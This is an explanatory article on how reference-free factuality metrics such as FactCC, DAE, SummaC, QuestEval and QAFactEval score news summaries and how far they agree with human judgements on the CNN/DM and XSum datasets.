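# Do reference-free factuality metrics agree with human judgements of news summaries?

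## Factuality scores and human judgements of news summaries

News articles are the standard test material for automatic summarization, and the computer-written summaries sometimes contain statements that the article does not support. A reference-free factuality metric automatically scores how well the article supports the summary, using only those two texts. Among the well-known metrics, FactCC, DAE and SummaC use a classifier to estimate whether the article implies the summary or parts of it, while QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the two texts.

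Reference-free factuality metrics partly agree with people who check or compare the same summaries, and how closely they agree depends on which systems wrote the summaries. When the systems differ in style, especially in how much wording they copy from the article, a metric can rank them in the opposite order from human readers.

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that metrics were about ten percentage points less accurate at telling good summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from bad ones when the summaries came from newer models than when they came from the oldest models in the collection. The newer models were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained on pairs of articles and summaries. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) studied GPT-3, a general language model that was instead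 prompted with a written instruction. Readers preferred GPT-3's summaries, but none of the five metrics reproduced the readers' ranking on both news datasets.

### Why researchers wanted metrics without a reference

ROUGE (2004), the usual score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) raised two objections to such scores. First, somebody has to write the references, and many datasets have only one per article, although many different summaries would be acceptable. Second, word counts weigh all parts of a sentence alike. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves nearly all of its words and word pairs in place.

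Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) give a real example in *Neural Text Summarization*. A news article reported that a teacher, Brady Olson, had tackled a student who opened fire at a school, but in the generated summary Olson opened fire. Every word of that false sentence appears in the article, and a correct summary would use most of them too, so the mistake barely lowers a score based on shared words.

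Checking the summary against the article avoids both problems, but it can reward a poor summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that an article always supports its own first sentence, so a program that copied only that sentence would get a perfect score for consistency. The paper therefore recommends using such metrics together with ROUGE.

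### CNN/DM and XSum

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. CNN/DM consists of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them as the reference summaries. XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, consists of 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each with a one-sentence summary. Their comparison of the datasets shows how far apart the two are:

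| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Average summary length (sentences) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| ROUGE-1 score for copying the article's opening | 29 | 41 | 16 |

CNN/DM summaries are largely extractive, meaning they reuse the article's wording. XSum summaries are abstractive, meaning they reword and combine the article's content. Density, a common measure of this difference, is the average length of the copied passage to which each word of a summary belongs. A 20-word summary copied as one continuous passage has a density of 20, while one copied as ten separate two-word phrases has a density of 2. *Newsroom* (2018) reports higher density for CNN/DM than for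 any other dataset or publisher in its comparison. Fine-tuned summarizers learn the style of their training data, so a model trained on CNN/DM tends to copy and a model trained on XSum tends to rephrase.

XSum uses the introductory sentence of each BBC story as the summary and the remaining text as the article. Facts that a journalist gave only in that sentence, such as a person's first name, therefore appear in the summary but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check 500 of these human-written references and found unsupported content in 76.9% of them. Models trained to imitate such references learn to add unsupported content. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), annotators found at least one factual error in 92% of the machine summaries of XSum articles, compared with 43% for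 CNN/DM.

### Consistency, truth and two kinds of error

A summary is factually consistent when the article supports every statement in it. Many papers call the same property "factuality" or "faithfulness". Consistency is judged only against the article, so a summary that repeats the article's mistake is still consistent. A summary can also be inconsistent because it adds a correct fact that the article doesn't support. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one BBC article about the contest for mayor of London never mentioned the year. The journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly placed the election in 2016, which made them inconsistent with the article.

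The distinction between unsupported and false content matters more when a summarizer adds true information that isn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the content of 1,869 inconsistent summaries against sources such as Wikipedia and Google. Even for the best model, over 90% of the unsupported content was false, so treating "unsupported" as "wrong" was rarely a mistake for those systems. But the best model, which was pretrained on general text, also produced the largest share of true additions, and that share will probably grow as models encode more facts. Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting true background knowledge in a summary, but noted that the field had no consensus. The metrics treat any unsupported content as an error because they check summaries only against the article.

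Factual errors can be intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic error contradicts or garbles the article, while an extrinsic error adds something the article neither supports nor contradicts. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate both with a short text about the US drug regulator's approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Saying in a summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine would be an intrinsic error. Mentioning Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would be an extrinsic error, because there is nothing about China in the text.

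The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) class an invented death toll from an Italian earthquake as extrinsic, although the article said there were no immediate reports of injuries. The error could equally be called intrinsic, as a contradiction of the article. The choice doesn't matter when summaries are judged only as consistent or inconsistent, because either kind of error makes a summary inconsistent.

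### What people are asked to judge

Human judgement of summaries comes in several forms, and a metric can agree with one and not another.

- **A yes/no label.** Wang and colleagues showed crowd workers the article and one summary sentence at a time, and asked whether the sentence was consistent with the article. They took the majority of three answers for each sentence and averaged over the sentences, which gives each summary a score between 0 and 1.
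- **A rating from 1 to 5.** Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of consistency, along with coherence, fluency and relevance, from experts and crowd workers for 16 systems on 100 CNN/DM articles.
- **Marked spans.** The annotators of Maynez and colleagues highlighted the words that the article did not support and labelled each passage intrinsic or extrinsic.
- **A preference.** Goyal and colleagues showed people three summaries of the same article and asked for the best and the worst.

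Researchers often convert one form of human judgement into another, which can discard a lot of detail. To build a common test, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, counted a rated summary as consistent only if every annotator had given it a 5. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 therefore gets the same label as one that is entirely false. Recent work often judges each sentence separately. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) sorts sentences into supported ones and two kinds of error, contradicted and unverifiable. GPT-5.5 did the sorting and matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences.

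People's preferences between summaries reflect more than factual accuracy. Goyal and colleagues deliberately left quality undefined and asked people to choose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. Participants explained their choices by length, missing key points and irrelevant detail, as well as by misleading content. The instructions told them to check the facts and mark down summaries that got them wrong, so their votes carry some information about errors, but it is impossible to tell how much from the votes alone. If readers prefer system A and a metric scores system B higher, B may be more accurate but less interesting. Showing that the metric is wrong requires checking the summaries for errors.

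### Three measures of agreement

**Correlation over single summaries** compares the metric's score with the human score for each summary. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation, and some papers multiply it by 100. Pearson's version measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their rank order. On CNN/DM, Wang and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.18 between human labels of consistency and ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary. Their own question-based metric, QAGS, reached 0.55. On XSum the figures were 0.09 and 0.17. QAGS, which uses no reference, therefore did better on both datasets but left most of the variation in the XSum labels unexplained.

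Pooling summaries from different datasets can make a metric seem to agree with human judgements more than it does. Suppose a metric gives every XSum summary a low score and every CNN/DM summary a high one. People also find more errors in XSum summaries, so the pooled correlation can be fairly high even if the metric cannot tell a good XSum summary from a bad one. Pagnoni and colleagues observed this pattern in FEQA, a question-based metric. Its scores clearly tracked human judgements across all the data, but barely did within each combination of system and dataset. They therefore switched to partial correlations, which remove the effect of system and dataset before comparing scores.

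**Balanced accuracy** treats the metric as a pass/fail test, in which every summary that scores above a chosen threshold counts as consistent. It averages the percentage of consistent summaries that pass and the percentage of inconsistent summaries that fail. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6% across the six datasets that Laban and colleagues assembled. On the dataset with the highest share, a metric that passes every summary would have an ordinary accuracy of 90.6% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

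**Kendall's tau over system rankings** leaves single summaries behind. As Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) set out in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, one averages the metric's scores for each system, does the same with the human scores, and goes through all pairs of systems. If P is the number of pairs that both averages put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

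τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. A value of 0.65 means the two rankings agree on about 82% of pairs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports values of 0.61 to 0.78 between human and language-model judgements of summary quality.

A high tau does not prove that a metric detects errors. In the data of Fabbri and colleagues, density reached a tau of 0.65 with the experts' consistency ratings because the systems that copied long passages also made fewer mistakes. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, reached 0.53 with eleven references per article to help it, so overlap scores can track consistency. Tau also tends to be higher when the systems are far apart in quality. Deutsch and colleagues found that typical papers reported gains of about half a ROUGE-1 point on CNN/DM, and that for differences smaller than this the score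 had almost no relation to the human ranking. They studied reference-based scores and ratings of content, but systems that differ widely are easier for any metric to rank.

### A metric that is right about summaries and wrong about systems

An invented example shows how factuality scores and human judgements can disagree. System A copies sentences from the article, and system B rewrites them. Each summarizes two articles. A's second summary joins halves of two sentences and so attributes a minister's remark to her opponent. The other three summaries are consistent with their articles. The metric's score depends partly on whether the article supports the summary and partly on how familiar the wording is.

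| Summary | Human label | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A1, copied | consistent (1) | 0.95 |
| A2, copied and wrongly joined | inconsistent (0) | 0.45 |
| B1, reworded | consistent (1) | 0.65 |
| B2, reworded | consistent (1) | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the metric classifies all four summaries correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 100%. Its Pearson correlation with the human labels is 0.68, higher than QAGS achieved on CNN/DM. Yet the metric ranks system A above system B, with averages of 0.70 and 0.625, while the human labels rank B above A, with averages of 1.0 and 0.5. Because these are the only two systems, tau is −1. A has the higher metric average because its flawless copy scored high enough to offset the low score of its false summary.

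Real metrics show signs of the same weakness. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that two of them ranked pairs of systems no better than density did, and were relatively poor at ranking systems that were both abstractive and faithful.

In the invented case, averaging the pass/fail verdicts instead of the raw scores would correctly put B ahead, but this depends on the threshold. A developer who had seen only system A's summaries might well have chosen 0.7, which separates A1 from A2 perfectly. Both of B's summaries would then fail, and B would come last again. The best threshold does shift in practice. For every metric that Tang and colleagues examined, it was higher on average on CNN/DM than on XSum.

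## How FactCC, DAE, SummaC, QuestEval and QAFactEval compute a score

FactCC, DAE and SummaC are based on entailment, while QuestEval and QAFactEval are based on question answering (QA). One text entails another if a person who accepts the first would normally conclude that the second is true. All five metrics use neural networks trained on other material, such as artificially altered sentences or questions about Wikipedia articles. A true summary that looks very different from this material can get a low score.

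### FactCC: a classifier trained on altered sentences

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC from BERT, a neural network pretrained on general English text. FactCC takes the whole article and one sentence of the summary, and outputs the probability that the sentence is consistent with the article. The score for a longer summary is the average of its sentences' probabilities. Kryściński and colleagues used the whole article because a summary sentence may paraphrase several passages, and an article sentence often contains a pronoun whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence.

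Such a classifier needs many labelled examples. The team tried to collect labels from crowd workers, but the workers agreed with one another too little. Instead, a program produced the training examples from CNN/DM articles, with no human labelling:

1. The program picks a random sentence from an article and stores it as a consistent example.
2. Google's translation service translates the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. The resulting paraphrase also counts as consistent.
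3. The program corrupts the consistent sentences, paraphrases included, and labels the results inconsistent.
4. It duplicates or deletes random words in examples of both kinds, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy writing.

There are four kinds of corruption:

| Corruption | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Name swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
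| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

The replacement names and numbers come from the same article, so the classifier cannot find the error just by looking for words missing from the article. The procedure yielded 1,003,355 examples, 49.8% of them consistent.

Every consistent example is therefore either an article sentence or a back-translation of one, so none condenses a paragraph or combines facts from two places. Kryściński and colleagues justified this by noting that summarizers at the time mostly paraphrased single sentences and short passages. The training data are a poor match for more abstractive summarizers, and FactCC is likely to mark down a true sentence that draws on several parts of the article. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) lists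 FactCC's failure to classify highly abstractive summaries correctly as a limitation. Kryściński and colleagues suggested adding claims that cover several article sentences.

The corruptions also limit which errors FactCC can detect. Most of the misclassifications the team inspected involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to produce with a rule. FactCC also misses errors between summary sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence, because the classifier receives only one summary sentence at a time.

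A variant called FactCCX also highlights the article passage relevant to the claim and the words in the claim that may be wrong. Crowd workers who saw the highlights finished their checks 21% faster than workers who did not. They also agreed with each other more often, though agreement was still low. Their kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.16 without highlights, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

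### DAE: one decision per grammatical relation

FactCC gives a whole sentence one probability, even if only one word in it is wrong. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) split this into a separate decision for each dependency arc. A program called a dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, and each link is an arc. If the article contains "The protesters blocked the bridge" but the summary has "The police blocked the bridge", the summary's arc between "blocked" and its object, "bridge", is still right, and only the arc between "blocked" and its subject, "police", is wrong.

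DAE, short for dependency arc entailment, first runs the source text and the generated text together through ELECTRA, a pretrained network similar to BERT. The network turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects its context. For each arc *a* in the generated text, DAE joins the numbers for the two linked words and for the type of link, and a final layer converts them into a probability *p(a)* that the source supports the relation. The score is the average over all the arcs:

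score = (1 / number of arcs) × Σ p(a)

DAE averages the probabilities of a summary's arcs. Goyal and Durrett also tried using the lowest probability, which is more logical because, strictly, one unsupported arc makes a text inconsistent, but they found it very unstable. With averaging, a summary can score high despite an error. If DAE assigns a probability of 1 to nineteen of a summary's twenty arcs and 0 to the false one, the score is still 0.95.

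The 2020 version of DAE learned from automatically labelled paraphrases. Goyal and Durrett took 20,000 sentence pairs from a large paraphrase collection and had a paraphrasing model generate ten more versions for each. They assumed that the model's lowest-ranked versions contained the most errors. A dependency arc counted as supported if it also occurred in the original sentence or its known paraphrase. Other arcs in the three lowest-ranked versions counted as unsupported, unless the top-ranked version also contained them, in which case they stayed unlabelled. This gave 520,000 labelled arcs.

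These labels had 82% agreement with the researchers' own on 100 sentence pairs. In some of the disagreements, the procedure had labelled valid synonyms as unsupported. In others, it had labelled arcs as supported when they matched the source exactly but appeared in the wrong context. Both errors train the model to give too much weight to wording that matches the source.

Another of their experiments shows how much DAE's handling of reworded text depends on its training examples. They trained a DAE model on sentences in which a program had swapped random words, with no paraphrases among the supported examples. On correct sentences that used synonyms, this model accepted only 29.6% of the arcs. The model trained on generated paraphrases accepted 82.9%, and 96.0% once they added synonym examples to its training data. FactCC's back-translated sentences presumably give it some of the same tolerance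 for rewording.

Even the improved model rejected some harmless substitutions, such as "changes" for "variations", and Goyal and Durrett reported that it was less accurate on synonyms than on invented content. It may also score generalizations too low, because its training data consist mainly of paraphrases and contain few one-way inferences. In their example, a text mentions the Australian Prime Minister, John Howard, and a second sentence calls Howard a political representative of Australia. The second sentence follows from the first but does not paraphrase it. Summaries often replace a specific description with a general one in this way.

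**The 2021 version**, from Goyal and Durrett's *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, was trained on 2,000 XSum summaries in which annotators for Maynez and colleagues had marked the unsupported words. An arc counted as unsupported if either of its two words was marked. The model now took the full article and the summary as input, and it applied the strict rule that one unsupported arc makes the whole summary inconsistent.

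On 500 other XSum summaries, the DAE model trained on human labels reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7%, while DAE models trained on synthetic data reached 51% to 53%, barely above guessing. The detail of the human labels also mattered. A classifier trained on the same 2,000 summaries with only a yes/no label for each reached 65.6%.

The improvement did not carry over to CNN/DM. The best model trained on the XSum labels scored 55.9% there, while a DAE model trained on FactCC-style corruptions scored 76.7%. Goyal and Durrett attribute this to the different mistakes summarizers make on the two datasets. In their sample of XSum summaries by a fine-tuned BART model, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. In CNN/DM summaries, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One such summary placed two Delaware boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital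 after a trip there.

Results for "DAE" therefore depend on the version. The 2021 version's strict rule also creates a problem with long summaries. If the model wrongly rejected 2% of true arcs, and these errors were independent, it would reject about 33% of flawless summaries with 20 arcs and about 70% of those with 60. Goyal and Durrett trained the models on one-sentence summaries and described the extension to longer ones as straightforward, but did not test this effect.

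Neither version penalizes a summary for what it omits. Goyal and Durrett point out that if the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the output is only "In the morning", the output gets a high score because the source supports every arc in it. This is the correct result for a metric of factual consistency. QuestEval handles omissions differently.

### SummaC: comparing every pair of sentences

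Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had long had NLI models trained on large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs, but early attempts to apply them to summaries failed. Laban and colleagues attributed this to input length, because the models were trained on single sentences but were given entire articles. In one of their examples, an NLI model assigned a 91% probability that the whole article entailed the summary, although the article did not support the summary's last sentence.

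SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every possible pair. For an article with four sentences and a summary with three, this gives twelve probabilities of entailment:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | **0.98** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | **0.99** | 0.00 |
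| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of the metric, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), needs no further training. It takes the highest value in each column, which is the strongest support that any article sentence offers, and averages these values over the summary:

score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

The score would be 0.985 without the unsupported third sentence. Laban and colleagues compared ways of reducing the table to one number. Taking the maximum and then the mean gave the best balanced accuracy on their six datasets, 72.1%. Averaging in both steps gave 62.8%, because most article sentences are unrelated to any given summary sentence. Taking the maximum and then the minimum, so that the lowest-scoring summary sentence determines the score, gave 68.8%.

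The highest value in a column can be a fluke, so the second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It sorts the values of each column into 50 equal bins between 0 and 1 and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column above would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two values are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. A small convolutional layer then converts the counts into a score for the sentence, in effect by multiplying each count by a learned weight and adding up the results. The summary's score is again the average over its sentences. Because the layer has so few weights, 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples were enough to train it. This version reached 74.4% on the same datasets.

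**A true sentence that neither article sentence entails.** Comparing sentences in pairs has a weakness, which an invented example makes clear. An article contains these two sentences:

- The council voted on Monday to close the Harbour Street library.
- The library opened in 1931.

The summary reads, "The council voted to close a library that opened in 1931." The article supports this, but its first sentence does not mention the year and its second does not mention the vote. A perfect NLI model would therefore find that neither sentence entails the summary. If the two probabilities were 0.06 and 0.03, SummaC-ZS would give the summary 0.06, close to the 0.04 for the unsupported sentence in the table. A summary that copied the two article sentences would score nearly 1.

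SummaC-Conv cannot correct this because it works from the same table. All the values for the combined sentence fall into the lowest bins, as they do for an invented claim, so no choice of weights can separate the two columns. A better NLI model would not help, since the individual decisions are already right.

Laban and colleagues recognized this problem and tested larger units. Splitting the article into two-sentence blocks raised SummaC-Conv's accuracy only slightly, from 74.4% to 74.7%. This helps when both facts are in the same block. The first block contains sentences 1 and 2 and the next contains sentences 3 and 4, so the split doesn't help with a summary that combines sentences 2 and 3.

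Comparing each summary sentence with the whole article would solve the problem in principle, but the effect on accuracy depends on the NLI model. With a model trained only on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, the zero-shot version scored 57.4% on whole articles and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With SummaC's default model, which was also trained on VitaminC, a set of closely matched true and false claims, it scored slightly higher on whole articles (73.1%) than on sentence pairs (72.1%). Laban and colleagues still recommended sentence pairs, which did well with both models. But their results suggest that splitting the article mainly compensates for a weak NLI model and could be unnecessary with a stronger one.

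The NLI model's training data also affect performance. A large model trained on SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, reached only 66.6% in the zero-shot version, 5.5 points below the default model.

### QuestEval: accuracy and coverage in one score

QA-based scorers use a question-answering model that can search the whole article for an answer, so they do not need to match article sentences with summary sentences. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from both the article and the summary, for two different purposes.

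QuestEval first picks out the names and nouns in a text as possible answers. T5, a pretrained network that generates text, then writes a question for each one. A second T5 model answers the question from the same text, and QuestEval drops the question if the answer is wrong. Both models were trained on questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD 2.0) and news articles (NewsQA).

**Precision** uses the questions generated from the summary. The model answers each of them from the article, and QuestEval compares this answer with the one in the summary:

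precision = (1/n) × Σ F1(answer from the article, answer from the summary)

Here n is the number of questions. F1 measures the word overlap between two answers, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. If the summary contains a wrong name, the article should yield a different answer and the F1 should be low.

**Recall** uses the questions generated from the article and measures how many of them the summary can answer:

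recall = Σ w(q) × (1 − u(q)) / Σ w(q)

Here u(q) is the model's estimated probability that the summary contains no answer to question q, and w(q) is the question's weight. The weights can all be 1, or a separate model can set them by estimating how important each question is. That model learned which questions human-written reference summaries tend to contain answers to.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

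QuestEval = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall measures how much of the article a summary covers. A short summary can be entirely true and still leave most questions about the article unanswered. Suppose an article yields 20 equally weighted questions. Summary A is one accurate sentence that answers 5 of them. Summary B is longer and answers 10, but it gives the wrong answer to 2 of the 10 questions generated from it.

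| | Precision | Recall | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, no errors | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B: longer, with errors | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

B gets the higher score even though only A is factually consistent. A summary with a recall of 0.25 cannot score above 0.40, however accurate it is.

Recall can even reward an error. Scialom and colleagues give the example of an article about a guard who slipped and fell outside Buckingham Palace, with the question of where the Changing of the Guard took place. One summary wrongly names St James's Palace, and another leaves out the location. They mark both as failures on this question, but the recall formula depends only on whether the summary contains an answer, so the false summary gets credit that the incomplete but true one does not. The error lowers the score only through precision.

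Scialom and colleagues used answerability for recall, even though it can credit wrong answers, because F1 can give 0 to equivalent answers that are worded differently, such as "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics". They kept F1 for precision because a question about the summary must have the same answer in the article. A true summary can therefore lose precision if it abbreviates a name or describes a person differently.

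Their own tests show what recall does to the score. The table gives Pearson correlations with SummEval's expert ratings for CNN/DM and with human labels for XSum:

| Version | Consistency, CNN/DM | Consistency, XSum | Relevance, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.465 | 0.327 | 0.222 |
| Recall only | 0.305 | 0.139 | 0.376 |
| Full score, learned weights | 0.420 | 0.290 | 0.392 |

Adding recall makes the score a better measure of relevance and a worse measure of consistency. This was a reasonable choice for Scialom and colleagues, who wanted one metric for several aspects of quality, but it is less reasonable when others use the metric to detect factual errors. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *QAFactEval*, warning that using questions generated from the article may conflate consistency with relevance.

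Short summaries do not always get low QuestEval scores. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, four summarizers had average scores between 0.80 and 0.83 on XSum, where summaries are one sentence long, and between 0.72 and 0.78 on CNN, where they are about three. However, XSum articles are also shorter, and the averages do not separate precision from recall.

### QAFactEval: better components and a penalty for unanswerable questions

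Fabbri and colleagues dropped the questions generated from the article and tested many options for each of the remaining steps. The resulting metric works as follows:

1. **Answer selection.** A parser picks out the short noun phrases of the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. **Question generation.** A BART model writes a question for each phrase. It learned from pairs of statements and questions.
3. **Filtering.** An ELECTRA model tries to answer each question from the summary itself. QAFactEval discards the question if the model finds no answer, or one that overlaps too little with the original phrase.
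4. **Answering.** The same model answers the remaining questions from the article. If it classifies a question as unanswerable, the score for that question is 0.
5. **Answer overlap.** Otherwise, a further model called LERC rates how well the article's answer matches the phrase from the summary. It learned from 40,000 human ratings of answers, so it can recognize a match between different words.
6. **Averaging.** The score is the mean over all the questions that passed the filter.

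Fabbri and colleagues illustrate this with a two-sentence article: "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." In the summary, the Knicks beat the Bucks. The metric generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" from the phrase "the Bucks" and finds the answer "the Rockets" in the article. The overlap score for the two answers is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the metric detects the error.

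An entailment-based scorer that uses the highest support score from any article sentence also gives the false summary a low score, 0.08. That score comes from the sentence about the excited fans, which is irrelevant to the claim. The relevant sentence contradicts the summary and has a support score of 0.03. The difference is harmless here, but an irrelevant sentence can determine the summary's score.

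A second example shows a true summary losing credit. The article reports that the rock group Twisted Sister will make its 2016 tour its last and will also perform two shows in honour of a man named Pero. The summary says, "The band will perform two shows." The generated question is "Who will perform two shows?", and the ELECTRA model wrongly classifies it as unanswerable, so the score is 0. If forced to answer, the model would say "Twisted Sister", and LERC would rate the match with "the band" at 0.80, while F1 would give it 0 because the phrases share no words. LERC's higher rating does not affect the score because the penalty for unanswerable questions applies first. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too general. Summaries often use general terms for people and organizations that the article names, so this kind of mistake could be fairly common.

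The wording of the question can affect the score as much as the content of the summary. In a third example, a summary correctly states that the former footballer Paul Merson is unhappy about Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. One model generated the natural question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" The answer from the article, "he shouldn't have been in the squad", scored only 0.30. The BART model in QAFactEval generated a clumsy question that repeated more of the summary, including "to the England squad last week". The answer to that question was "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.00.

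To find out which components matter, Fabbri and colleagues replaced one at a time and measured balanced accuracy on the validation data of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues had assembled:

| Change to QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Ask only about named entities | 66.4% |
| Use QuestEval's question generator | 67.0% |
| Compare answers by exact match | 68.4% |
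| Compare answers by F1, as in QuestEval | 71.7% |
| Use a different answering model | 75.7% to 77.4% |
| No filtering of questions | 73.8% |
| No zero for unanswerable questions | 72.1% |
| Neither filtering nor the zero | 67.4% |

Asking only about named entities, such as people and places, causes the largest loss. The summaries contained three of these on average, while the other ways of selecting answers found more than ten phrases per summary. With so few questions, the metric misses many errors.

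Question generation is nearly as important. About 47% of the words in the questions from QuestEval's generator did not occur in the summary, compared with about 20% for the BART model. QuestEval's questions sometimes contained invented details or were hard to answer. BART's questions were also longer, at about 17 words or word pieces instead of 10, which gave the answering model more context.

Replacing the answering model made little difference, but Fabbri and colleagues changed only the model that supplied the answers. They kept the same ELECTRA model for deciding whether a question was answerable. That decision clearly matters, since the metric lost 5.4 points without the answerability penalty. It matters because a summary can put a correct name in the wrong context. If the answering model must always give an answer, it may return that name from elsewhere in the article, and the comparison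 then counts the false statement as correct. The rule that makes the Twisted Sister summary lose its score also catches such errors.

These figures probably overstate the full metric's performance somewhat, because Fabbri and colleagues chose the combination of components that did best on the validation data and then used the same data for the comparison. This selection alone is unlikely to explain the large differences, but differences of a point or less, such as those between several answering models, mean little.

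### Reading the scores

The five metrics use different scales. Goyal and colleagues ran them all on summaries from up to four systems on each of four news datasets. The table shows the lowest and highest average score that any system received on any dataset. It also gives the speeds measured on a single graphics processor by Laban and colleagues, who did not test QAFactEval.

| Metric | Lowest average | Highest average | Articles per minute |
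|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.18 | 0.72 | 13,900 |
| DAE | 0.30 | 0.85 | 755 |
| SummaC | −0.33 | 0.24 | about 430 |
| QuestEval | 0.71 | 0.83 | 23 |
| QAFactEval | 1.86 | 4.47 | not measured |

An average score of 0.7 would be among the highest for FactCC but lower than any for QuestEval. QAFactEval's scores go above 1 because LERC rates answers from 1 to 5, although the examples in the paper use a scale from 0 to 1. SummaC's negative averages cannot come from the formula above, because an average of probabilities is never negative. The software must have combined the probabilities differently, for instance by subtracting the probability of contradiction from that of entailment.

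The scores also differ in meaning. FactCC outputs a classifier's confidence, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the summary is correct. SummaC-ZS comes closer to measuring a proportion, and its score was 0.67 in the example where two of three sentences had support. The averaged version of DAE behaves similarly with arcs, and QAFactEval with noun phrases. These three metrics penalize a single false statement less in a long summary than in a short one, whereas a human giving yes/no labels would mark both summaries "inconsistent".

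Reference-free metrics score a summary without comparing it to a human-written one, but their training may still use human-written summaries. Goyal and colleagues object that FactCC and DAE learned from reference summaries as positive examples and therefore give higher scores to summaries in the style of the standard datasets. This is not quite right for the original FactCC, which took its consistent examples from article sentences, or for the 2020 version of DAE, which learned from paraphrases. The objection fits some later versions better, because Goyal and Durrett used reference summaries to build new synthetic training data in 2021. It also applies to QuestEval's learned weights, which favour the questions that reference summaries answer. Laban and colleagues switched these weights off in their tests because the weights lowered QuestEval's accuracy.

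## Agreement with human labels on individual summaries

The most direct test of a metric is to count how often its output matches human labels of summaries as consistent or inconsistent. In the main tests of this kind, the five metrics mostly reach a balanced accuracy between 60% and 80%, where guessing gives 50%. They usually do worse on XSum than on CNN/DM. Within CNN/DM, they do worse on summaries from recent summarizers than on those from old ones. The ranking of the metrics changes from test to test.

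### The SummaC benchmark

Laban and colleagues built the SummaC benchmark, which shares its name with their metric, from the six largest collections of labelled news summaries they could find:

| Dataset | Articles | Summaries in the test set | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DM | 400 | 49.8% |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 1,250 | 10.2% |
| Polytope | CNN/DM | 634 | 6.6% |
| FactCC's test data | CNN/DM | 503 | 85.0% |
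| SummEval | CNN/DM | 850 | 90.6% |
| FRANK | both | 1,575 | 33.2% |

Each metric has a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen on that dataset's validation set. The overall result is the unweighted average of the six balanced accuracies. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Rating Roulette* (2025), which tests language models as judges.

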